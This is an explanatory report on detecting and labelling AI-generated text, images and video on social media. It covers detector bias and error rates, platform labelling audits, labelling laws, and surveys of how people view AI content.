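The researchers set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag 1% of human texts in the detectors' development data. On social media comments, their false positive rates were about 9 to 21 times higher. Retraining RAIDAR on some of the old posts it had wrongly flagged reduced its false positive rate on the YouTube comments only modestly, to between 9% and 15%.

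Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal comments slightly more often than conservative ones. On Reddit, RADAR and RAIDAR clearly did, but Binoculars showed almost no difference and Ghostbuster flagged the Republican subreddit more often. On YouTube, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged Fox comments more often than CNN comments but less often than MSNBC comments. These results are more consistent with each detector having its own bias than with a general bias against liberals. The communities also differ in subject and style, which could affect the scores regardless of politics.

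The results for r/BlackPeopleTwitter were just as mixed. RADAR and Binoculars flagged its comments more often than those of the two political communities, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged them less often. The results were more consistent for comments about LGBTQ+ people on the three YouTube channels. RADAR, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster all flagged these comments more often than the same channel's comments overall. On CNN, for example, Ghostbuster flagged 28% of them, compared with 17% of all comments. Again, the audit can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of who was writing.

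None of the four detectors in the audit is a leading commercial product, so the results don't show that every detector fails this badly. The commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's test made far fewer of these errors.

### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that several detectors wrongly flagged English essays as AI-generated more often when the writers were non-native speakers. Non-native speakers may use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable, and detectors based on word probabilities treat predictable text as more likely to be AI-generated. But the two groups of essays could also have differed in subject and purpose.

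To hold these constant, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used records from Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works. Each of the 135,389 pairs matched an academic text by a non-native speaker with a version edited by a native speaker. If detectors penalise non-native English, editing should lower their false positive rates. The table shows 7 of the 13 detectors, tested on texts from 2018 to 2022.

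| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Professional editing made MAGE less likely to flag the texts as AI-generated, but made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to. With some detectors, a non-native writer who pays for editing is therefore more likely to be falsely accused of using AI. Scores also tended to change more for texts that were edited more heavily.

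Park and colleagues' study can't be used to measure how much worse non-native writers fare than native ones, because it includes no texts that native speakers wrote from scratch. A detector that flags every document is also more likely to have an unsuitable threshold than a specific bias against non-native English, and the study used each detector's standard settings without adjusting them for academic writing.

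The rates also do not carry over to social media. Half of the original texts had more than 950 words, far longer than most posts. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, but it flagged 15% to 21% of the old Reddit comments. A non-native speaker who writes a 40-word post faces both problems, and Janga and Zhan suggest that such groups need their own tests and thresholds.

### Estimates of how much is AI-written

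Pangram's July 2026 report is one of the largest attempts to measure AI writing in people's feeds. The data come from people who agreed to share results from the company's browser extension, which checks posts as users scroll past them. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the data cover 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. The detector classified 13.8% of them as AI-generated.

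The share of posts flagged as AI-generated varied greatly between platforms and kinds of post. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts but 62% of those flagged, which implies that roughly a quarter of its posts and comments were flagged. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that the share was about 41% among LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words. The overall share was 10.0% on X and 4.4% on Reddit. Reddit's low figure was mostly due to replies, which made up 72% of its sample and were classified as human 98.1% of the time. Of Reddit's top-level posts, 11.6% were flagged.

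People who install an AI detector are not typical social media users. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound because these users are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high if many of them work in technology or marketing and follow people who use AI heavily. The extension also counted each post only once, however many users saw it. The results therefore describe the distinct posts that appeared in these feeds, and AI text could take up a larger or smaller share of people's reading time.

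Pangram sells an AI text detector, so it has a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI text. It reports a false positive rate of one in 10,000. Errors at that rate would hardly affect the estimate for LinkedIn, but a higher rate would matter for Reddit replies, of which at most 1.9% were flagged. If the false positive rate on short, informal text were actually 1%, about half of those flags could be mistakes.

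Originality.ai, another detector company, reported in January 2026 that 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts were "likely AI". This is well above Pangram's 41%, but the two samples are very different. Originality.ai's 3,368 posts came from only 99 influential profiles, so a few dozen people's habits could shift the result considerably. People with large followings may also be more likely to use AI to help them post regularly.

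Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied the wider web in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, using a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages that a public archive had collected in July 2026. The open version of EditLens found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of them. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT. Among those known to have been published after its release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date, and they may not be typical. In samples from 2026, signs of AI appeared on about 9% of .com pages, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

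The study is by the Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell detectors. Its sample is closer to random than Pangram's, but it contains few pages that require a login, so it is weak evidence about social media. Pew counted any page with an EditLens score of 0.2 or more, so its figure includes text that a person wrote and AI edited. As a check, Pew ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with EditLens on 96% of them. Both detectors label most pages human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

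Pangram's own report, Pew's study and Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn data give similar results, but all three depend on methods from Pangram, the company that developed EditLens. A mistake common to Pangram's models would affect all three, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Kapwing, a video-editing company, used people instead of a detector to classify YouTube Shorts, and PPC Land reports that 21% of the videos shown to new users counted as AI-generated slop. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, viewers mistook 37% of real clips for AI. Coders who made that mistake as often would have flagged more than 21% of a feed with no AI videos, so Kapwing's coders must have been more careful, or the slop must have been easier to recognise than the clips in the experiment. The 21% figure measures low quality as well as AI origin, so it can't be compared directly with the estimates for text.

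### Correcting an estimate for detector errors

The share of posts that a detector flags includes some human posts and leaves out the AI posts that it misses. If both error rates are known, they can be used to estimate the true share:

share flagged = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

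EditLens put 23.16% of Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn posts from 2025 and 2026 in its AI class. It also put 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT in that class, which serves as the false positive rate. Nobody has measured the true positive rate on LinkedIn posts. If it is 90%, then:

true share = (23.16 − 6.56) ÷ (90 − 6.56) = 16.60 ÷ 83.44 ≈ 20%

The correction is small in this case because the missed AI posts partly offset the human posts wrongly flagged as AI, but it would change with different error rates.

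| True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated share of AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.56% | 20% |
| 70% | 6.56% | 26% |
| 50% | 6.56% | 38% |
| 90% | 3% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |

The true positive rate matters most here. EditLens might catch 90% of posts pasted straight from a chatbot but far fewer of those that were then reworked. The calculation also assumes that every post is either AI-generated or not, but many LinkedIn posts are AI-assisted. Some of these fall into the AI class and others into the two middle classes, so the 20% doesn't correspond exactly to fully AI-generated posts.

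The estimate also assumes that the false positive rate has stayed the same since the older posts appeared. It may have risen if people have started to imitate the style of chatbots. The two sets of posts came from different data providers and could differ in language or subject. The assumption failed in the audit of old comments, where Binoculars flagged 14.6% of comments on the Republican subreddit in 2019 but only 10.0% in 2024. With a true positive rate of 90%, the formula gives an AI share of about −6% for 2024, which is impossible. The comments must have changed in some way that lowered the false positive rate.

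A detector's false positive rate on one kind of text can't be assumed to hold for another. Pew reported that the open version of EditLens gave only about 1% of webpages from before ChatGPT a score of 0.2 or more. In Wu and colleagues' data, LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT had an average score of 0.39. The posts may have scored higher because they were shorter or more promotional than most webpages, but Wu and colleagues also ran a compressed version of the model, which could have changed its scores.

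Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to the posts that Wu and colleagues collected. They left out posts of under 50 words, and they found many of the others through authors' recent likes and comments, which favours posts that attract attention. The correction also adjusts only the total, so it can't identify which posts are mislabelled. With an AI share of 20% and the error rates used above, about 23% of the posts that EditLens labels as AI would be by people.

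## How AI-generated images and video are detected and labelled

Software can recognise an AI-generated image or video in three ways. A classifier estimates from the pixels whether a generator produced them. A watermark detector checks for a hidden signal that the generator added, and a provenance reader looks in the file for a signed record of how the image or video was made. Platforms use these methods and creators' disclosures to decide which posts to label as AI-generated. Independent tests show that many AI-generated posts still go unlabelled.

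### Classifiers

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs and AI images. Some classifiers learn the faint patterns that generators leave in fine texture, which people usually can't see. Developers build others by taking a large model that already recognises objects and scenes and training it to tell AI images from photographs. As with trained text classifiers, the two sets of examples need to match in other respects, or the classifier may learn an irrelevant difference, such as how compressed the files are.

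Fine traces of AI generation are easy to damage. Platforms compress uploads, which discards small details, and a screenshot saves the picture at the screen's resolution. Many classifiers also shrink each image before examining it. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) gives 224 by 224 pixels as the typical size, which leaves a 12-megapixel photograph with about one pixel for every 240 in the original. The paper introduced ITW-SM, a collection of 10,000 real and AI images from four social media platforms, because classifiers that did very well on laboratory images often failed on images that people had shared online.

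*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten classifiers on ITW-SM, several other collections and a new one. The new collection contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated with claims about public events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly identified as real, for which guessing would score 50%.

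| Classifier | Standard test images (Synthbuster) | Social media images (ITW-SM) | Circulating images (WildAIGC-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 99.8% | 91.3% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 97.0% | 89.7% | 66.6% |
| OmniAID | 91.6% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| CO-SPY | 86.5% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| PGC | 80.5% | 75.1% | 50.5% |
| Average of all ten | 85.1% | 76.7% | 58.0% |

On average, the classifiers scored about eight points lower on social media images than on the standard images, but the change varied a lot. CO-SPY fell almost to chance, while OmniAID improved. The AI images in ITW-SM came from accounts and communities that openly post AI work, so probably few were meant to deceive.

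The much larger drop on WildAIGC-Bench may overstate the problem for an ordinary feed. Yu and colleagues accepted an AI image only if a source, such as a fact-check or the creator's own admission, documented how it was made. This favours images convincing or important enough for someone to investigate. Many of the AI images in the benchmark are also real photographs in which AI changed only a small part.

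On these images, the ten classifiers caught an average of 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. At those rates, only about a fifth of a classifier's flags would be correct in a feed where 10% of images are AI-made. PE-518 wrongly flagged far fewer photographs (1.7%), but it missed 77% of the AI images. A better threshold wouldn't fully solve this, because every classifier's AUC was 0.07 to 0.45 lower than its average on the other collections.

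Small edits were especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the AI-edited images, and tested 24 systems on both versions: the ten classifiers, six AI models specialised in image forensics and eight general-purpose chatbots. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems classified both versions as real. In one case, someone had used AI to erase two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems distinguished the edited picture from the original.

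The chatbots did better than the classifiers, with an average balanced accuracy of 73%. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. In a feed with 10% AI images, about 81% of the images it flagged would be AI-generated. Chatbots can use knowledge of the world as well as the pixels. For example, Kimi-K3 judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire.

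Some of the chatbots' success came from clues around the picture. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the original file, often a screenshot of a whole post, and a version cropped to the picture itself. Cropping raised the share that the classifiers caught by 5 percentage points on average but lowered the chatbots' share by 13. GPT-5.6 labelled a picture of a train as AI-generated because it had the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but labelled the same picture as real after cropping removed the watermark. The chatbots may also have seen some of these images during training, perhaps together with articles exposing them as fakes.

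A classifier's verdict is therefore an estimate, and "probably real" is especially weak evidence when the classifier gives most AI images that verdict. These results are for still images. Video classifiers can check single frames in the same way, but they can also look for unnatural changes between frames, so their accuracy could be quite different.

### Watermarks

Google's SynthID slightly changes the pixels of an image, or of every frame of a video, as one of Google's models generates it. The changes form a pattern too faint to see, but a matching detector can recognise it. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, the detector can usually still find it in a cropped or compressed copy, although drastic editing can destroy it.

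A SynthID match is strong evidence that a Google model produced or altered the file, but it does not show that the scene is invented, because a model can leave the same mark on a real photograph that it has only sharpened. For example, WildAIGC-Bench includes an image of an arrival at a hospital from a post that disclosed AI had enhanced it. A fact-checking organisation had also found an invisible watermark in the image.

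As with text watermarks, a negative result doesn't rule out AI, because the image may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. A general check would need the detectors for every watermark in use, and companies don't always share them. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced an invisible watermark that only it can read. It adds the watermark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads with a provenance record. TikTok should still be able to recognise such a video from the watermark if someone downloads it and uploads it again without the record, but YouTube and Facebook could not.

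### Provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. When a generator that supports the standard saves a file, it attaches a record of which tool made the content and whether AI was involved. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record and fingerprint with a private key.

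A platform that receives the file checks the signature and recalculates the fingerprint. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the new fingerprint won't match the recorded one. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so the record can show that a picture began as a photograph and that AI later altered it.

A valid provenance record proves who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but not that the signer told the truth or that a caption describes the right event. A missing record proves almost nothing, because most ordinary photographs don't have one and AI images easily lose theirs.

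| Change to the file | Classifier | Invisible watermark | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Traces become weaker | Usually survives | Survives if the software keeps the metadata |
| Cropping | Score can rise or fall | Usually survives if enough of the picture remains | Stays valid only if the editing program updates it |
| Screenshot | Traces become weaker | Often survives | Lost |
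| Upload to another platform | New compression weakens traces further | Usually survives, but the platform may have no detector for it | Often lost, or ignored |

Even an intact signal only helps if the platform checks for it. Meta AI, Meta's image generator, marks its images with a simpler metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

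### From the generator to the feed

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose the use of AI in videos such as a realistic one of a tornado approaching a real city. The upload form includes a question about this, and YouTube adds a label if the creator answers yes.

If she skips the question, YouTube can still label the video if it finds a C2PA record or knows she used one of its own AI tools. Since May 2026 it has also used automatic detection. YouTube announced this change in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), along with a more prominent position for the label on realistic AI content, which now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. For animated or clearly unrealistic videos, viewers still have to open the full description to see the label.

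The creator can remove a label that she thinks is wrong by changing her answer to no. This protects people whose real footage a classifier wrongly flags, but it also lets a dishonest uploader remove a correct label. The creator can't remove the label if she made the video with YouTube's tools, if a C2PA record identifies the video as fully AI-generated, or if YouTube staff applied the label after a manual review. If a creator repeatedly fails to disclose AI use, YouTube may delete her videos or stop her from earning money through its partner programme.

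A YouTube video without a label may still involve a lot of AI, because YouTube does not ask creators to disclose AI-written scripts, footage sharpened with AI or voiceovers in a clone of their own voice.

Suppose a viewer records the tornado video from a phone screen and posts the copy on Facebook. The copy has no C2PA record, so the label depends mainly on the new uploader. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires people to disclose realistic AI video and audio, but not images. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, notes that Meta could automatically label only still images, by reading their metadata, and needed uploaders to disclose AI video and audio.

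The Board's case shows how this can fail. On 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video seems to have come from TikTok, and the page did not disclose the use of AI. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's software did not send their reports to a human reviewer. Another Meta system put the video in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who had more material than they could handle and never assessed it.

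Meta has a stronger "High Risk AI" label for content that could seriously mislead the public, but only its policy staff can apply it. After the Board took up the case, these staff reviewed the video and decided that it was too late for a label to matter. The Board overruled them and criticised Meta's heavy reliance on self-disclosure, since a page posing as a news outlet would not disclose that its war footage was fake.

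Meta shows an "AI info" label on a post if the image's metadata indicates that AI created it. If the metadata indicates only that AI modified the image, users have to open a menu to find out. In 2026, Instagram began testing an optional label for whole accounts that reads "This profile posts content that was generated or modified with AI", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. Like Meta's video label, it depends on users disclosing that they used AI.

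TikTok's system is closer to YouTube's. Creators must disclose realistic AI content, and TikTok also uses its own detection models and C2PA records (Daily Mirror, *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*). In May 2024, TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label posts using Content Credentials, according to Fortune (2024).

TikTok had labelled about 1.3 billion videos when it announced its watermark in November 2025, and more than 3 billion by July 2026, according to ChannelX (2026). Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 330 million labelled items that users saw on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. These totals can't show how well either company's system works without the number of AI posts that got no label.

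### Audits of platform labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how often platforms fail to label AI content. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

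For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. The IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so the posts they failed to label came from the other two companies' tools. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

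This test was easy in one respect, because all three companies had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no signal, or remove the signal before posting. The audits also cover only a few hundred posts, and YouTube introduced its automatic detection after the second audit.

Some creators label their own posts, so the labelled share in a real feed could be higher than in the audits. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, examined the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #health and #history. About a quarter of the results contained AI imagery, and about half of those had a label, compared with a third of the posts in Indicator's second audit. But researchers can count only the AI videos they recognise, and a label makes a video easier to recognise, so the true labelled share may be lower than half.

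### Undisclosed AI images in US campaigns

Political candidates have reasons not to disclose using AI, because voters may trust them less if they do. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, identified 12,977 candidates in US elections from 2023 to 2025 and collected the candidate websites, emails and X posts they could find. A chatbot model, GPT-5.4-mini, classified 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated. Pangram's detector flagged 7.6% of the text samples as wholly or partly AI-written.

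The researchers then checked a random sample of 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from the candidate or from X in any of them. Among thousands of campaign websites, they found only one that mentioned AI-generated content, and it didn't specify which content was AI-generated.

The image detector is the weak point of the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues. They tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI. It matched the label for 78.3% of the images, while 16.5% were AI images it missed and 5.2% were real images it flagged as AI. They describe this as conservative because there were more misses than false alarms. However, the 5.2% is a share of all 340 images, and the false positive rate among the 170 real ones is about 10%. At that rate, the detector would flag more than 6.1% of the campaign images even if none were AI-generated.

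The real false positive rate on campaign images must therefore be lower than 10%, but nobody has measured it. Some of the test's labels may also have been wrong, because the earlier study had used another OpenAI model to identify AI images. An unknown number of the 505 posts may contain ordinary photographs or graphics with nothing to disclose.

The lack of disclosures is still informative unless nearly all the flags were wrong. Even if only 100 of the 505 posts contained AI images, a true disclosure rate above about 3% would be unlikely given that none were disclosed. The study did not analyse video, so it can't show whether campaigns disclose AI-generated video more often.

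Few of these omissions were necessarily illegal. Nearly half of US states have laws on AI in elections, but most cover only "materially deceptive" content, and many apply only in the last few months before a vote. These laws often wouldn't cover an AI-generated background on a campaign poster. Overall, candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI. Candidates for federal office in those states used slightly less, but Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the laws changed their behaviour.

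Spending records don't reliably show which candidates use AI-generated images either. The study matched 129 candidates to reports of spending on AI tools, and only four of them had paid for tools that can generate images or graphics. Candidates who use free tools have no spending to report, and a hired designer may use AI without the campaign knowing.

### Labelling law

The European Union's rules are broader. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate transparency duties for the companies that supply AI systems and for the people and organisations that use them.

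Suppliers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, so that others can detect their origin. The official wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires the marking to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". The requirement doesn't apply to tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

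A grace period for older systems, which covered only the duty to mark output, has just ended. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force in July 2026 and amended Article 111. Under the amended article, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, suppliers whose generators were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

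The EU's AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to tell the public when an image, audio clip or video is a deepfake. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Obvious satire, fiction and art need only a less intrusive notice. Professional users must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

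Much of what appears in a feed falls outside the disclosure duty. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is exempt, unless they regularly earn money from such posts. Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August 2026. Article 50 also does not require platforms to label what their users upload, so a platform can show an image without a label even if the supplier marked it as the law requires.

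China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must also check uploads and label posts they find or suspect to be AI-generated. From August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large AI companies to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find.

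## What people say about AI content in surveys

In surveys from 2026, most people say they often see AI content and trust it less than human work, and about half say AI has made content worse. Surveys provide much less evidence on whether people intend to use a platform less because of AI.

### The main surveys and their sponsors

Four surveys from the first half of 2026 cover most of these questions. Pangram's *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026) reports a YouGov poll that the detector company commissioned. Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026) comes from a company that sells marketing tools for social media. The consultancy Gartner (2026) presented its results at a conference for marketing executives. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, which has no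 commercial interest in this market, but the survey's questions are more about AI in general than about AI posts.

| Survey | Sample | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 2,557 US adults, April 2026 | 69% of people who use online content trust AI content less than human content |
| Sprout Social | 2,250 social media users in the US, UK and Australia, February 2026 | 56% see "AI slop" often or very often |
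| Gartner | 307 US consumers, March 2026 | 49% agree that generative AI has made the quality of available content worse |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | 40% expect AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and 16% positively |

The sponsors' interests show most clearly in the questions they chose. Pangram, which sells a tool that alerts people to AI content, asked whether people would like such a tool. TechSpot's *AI slop, privacy fears, and endless scrolling are making people fall out* (2026) makes the same point about Incogni, which removes people's personal data from the internet and focused its survey on data. The answers may still be honest, but a sponsor has little reason to ask a question that could make its product look unnecessary.

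### Noticing AI content

In Pangram's poll, 71% of people who use online content believed they saw AI-generated posts or articles at least several times a week, and 41% believed they saw them daily. Both figures could be roughly right, because if 10% of posts are AI-generated, someone who reads 50 posts a week will see about five.

But people would probably give similar answers even if there were much less AI content, because they so often mistake human posts for AI. A reader with the error rates from Temple University's experiment would suspect 39% of the posts in a feed with no AI content, and about 40% in a feed where one post in ten was made by AI. People who aren't looking for AI would suspect fewer posts, but their answers would still depend heavily on how suspicious they are.

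The wording of the question also matters. Baby boomers were the generation most likely to tell YouGov that they saw AI content every day (48%, compared with 37% of Gen Z). But in Sprout Social's survey, they were the least likely to say they often saw AI slop (37%), and 19% said they never saw it. The two surveys covered different countries, but the word "slop" may explain much of the reversal. Someone who finds an AI picture of a cat charming may not consider it slop, and some older users may not know the word.

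Pangram's headline figure is that 67% of people who use online content have seen AI content that they believed was false or misleading. But its figures for the four generations range from 43% to 55%, and an overall figure can't be higher than the figure for every large group in it. Either the percentages have different bases or some of them are wrong.

The same poll found that 84% of Reddit users had come across misleading AI content, compared with 67% of Facebook users. Users of either platform may have seen the content elsewhere, so these figures don't show that Reddit has more of it. In Pangram's own browser data, a smaller share of posts was flagged on Reddit than on LinkedIn or X. Reddit users may be more alert to AI, or quicker to suspect it.

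### Disliking and distrusting it

Gartner's 49% comes from a sample of only 307 consumers. Even if Gartner had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 55%. Among Gen Z and millennials, 57% agreed, but that figure comes from even fewer people. Gartner paraphrases the survey statement and doesn't report how many people disagreed and how many had no opinion. The statement also covers all kinds of content, not just social media posts.

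In a larger survey, of 1,539 US consumers in October 2025, half said they would prefer to give their business to brands that don't use generative AI in their advertising and other messages, according to Gartner (2026). People may hold a company with a marketing budget to a different standard from a friend who posts an AI picture.

Asking people only whether they agree or disagree with a statement tends to produce high figures, because some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. In Sprout Social's survey, 88% agreed that AI video tools had reduced their trust in the news they see on social media. But when asked how their trust in social media had changed over the past year, only 35% said it had fallen. So at least 53% agreed with the first statement while reporting that their trust in social media had stayed the same or risen. The gap is very wide, although the two answers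 don't strictly contradict each other, because news is only part of what people see on social media.

Sprout Social writes that AI slop and unverifiable information are having "the most direct impact" on the fall in trust. Misinformation was the most common reason for lower trust, at 30%, followed by "unregulated AI slop" at 20%. If those percentages refer to the 35% whose trust fell, only about 7% of all respondents blamed slop.

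Distrust is also different from dislike, since a viewer can enjoy a video without trusting it. A question about engagement in Pangram's poll comes closer to measuring dislike. In response, 61% said they were unlikely to read or engage with content they thought AI had made, and 31% said they were likely to. These answers apply only to posts that people recognise as AI, which may be why the LinkedIn engagement data don't show the same reluctance.

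Surveys give a mixed picture of young adults. In Sprout Social's survey, 34% of Gen Z said they were at least somewhat likely to interact with AI slop, and 40% said they were unlikely to. Among baby boomers, 56% said they were very unlikely to. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society, although younger adults also use chatbots more. Among all US adults, 24% use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, so some people who complain about AI content probably also make it.

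Good evidence from other countries is scarce. Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that trust in news was at its lowest since measurement began in 2015. It also found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used way of getting news. Together, these results suggest that falling trust doesn't necessarily make people stop using a source, though neither is specifically about AI posts.

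Academic researchers have started to break dislike of AI content down into parts. *Perceived AIGC saturation and AI content fatigue on short-video platforms* has separate questions on whether low-quality AI videos are common, whether plots and characters keep repeating, and how much effort it takes users to sort through the videos. Sorting could tire people even if every video were well made. Like the commercial surveys, the study measures users' impressions of their feeds rather than the feeds' actual content.

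### Wanting labels

People seem to want AI content labelled, but the surveys don't measure this demand well. Sprout Social asked people to choose the one thing they wished brands would stop doing on social media in 2026. Posting AI content without a label came first, at 28%, followed by engagement bait, such as deliberate typos, at 23%. Baby boomers put engagement bait first. The 72% who gave other answers may also want labels but be more annoyed by something else.

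In Pangram's poll, 75% of people who use online content were interested in an app or browser extension that would alert them to AI content. Expressing interest is easy, and far fewer people might install such a tool, pay for it or put up with its mistakes. The tool would also give them a detector's guess, whereas a label from a brand or creator would be based on what the person who made the post knows.

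### Saying that one will use a platform less

None of these surveys reports how many people plan to leave a platform, or spend less time on it, because of AI content. Sprout Social came closest by asking whether people had "unfollowed, muted or blocked a brand or creator" because the content "felt like AI slop (i.e., low-effort or repetitive)". Half of Gen Z said yes, as did 44% of millennials, 38% of Gen X and 29% of baby boomers, or about 40% of the whole sample.

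The question describes slop without mentioning AI again, so someone could truthfully answer yes after muting a company whose human employees posted the same joke every week. People who mute an account also normally keep using the app, and may enjoy it more.

Sprout Social also asked which personal goal was most influencing people's social media habits for the rest of 2026, and 21% chose disconnecting or reducing screen time for their mental health. The option didn't mention AI, and the differences by age don't suggest that AI was the reason. Gen Z was the most likely to have dropped accounts over slop but the least likely to choose this goal (15%), while baby boomers were the least likely to have dropped accounts and the most likely to choose it (29%).

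### What people object to

Surveys with fixed answers don't reveal much about why people dislike AI content. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, looked for reasons in 516 Reddit posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025 that contained the phrase "AI slop". These came from six communities, some about platforms such as YouTube and Instagram and others about AI failures. Li sorted the posts and comments into themes, sometimes more than one for the same comment, and Banks reviewed the result.

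| Theme | Posts and comments | Most common topics |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Visual flaws (108), immoral or cruel scenes (92), incoherent stories (63) |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Too much of it (43), platforms getting worse (41), loss of control over the feed (30) |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming the people responsible (60), harm to society (25), ways to avoid or fight it (24) |
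| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for the older internet (12) |

The visual complaints were about merged bodies, distorted faces and misspelt signs, such as one that read "expror" instead of "exit". Better generators will remove many of these flaws, but they won't resolve the second-largest group of complaints, which were about the videos' subject matter: kittens in a blender, puppies left on train tracks, sexualised cat people. Another 39 complaints were about false content. One person wrote that their parents had given up prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements.

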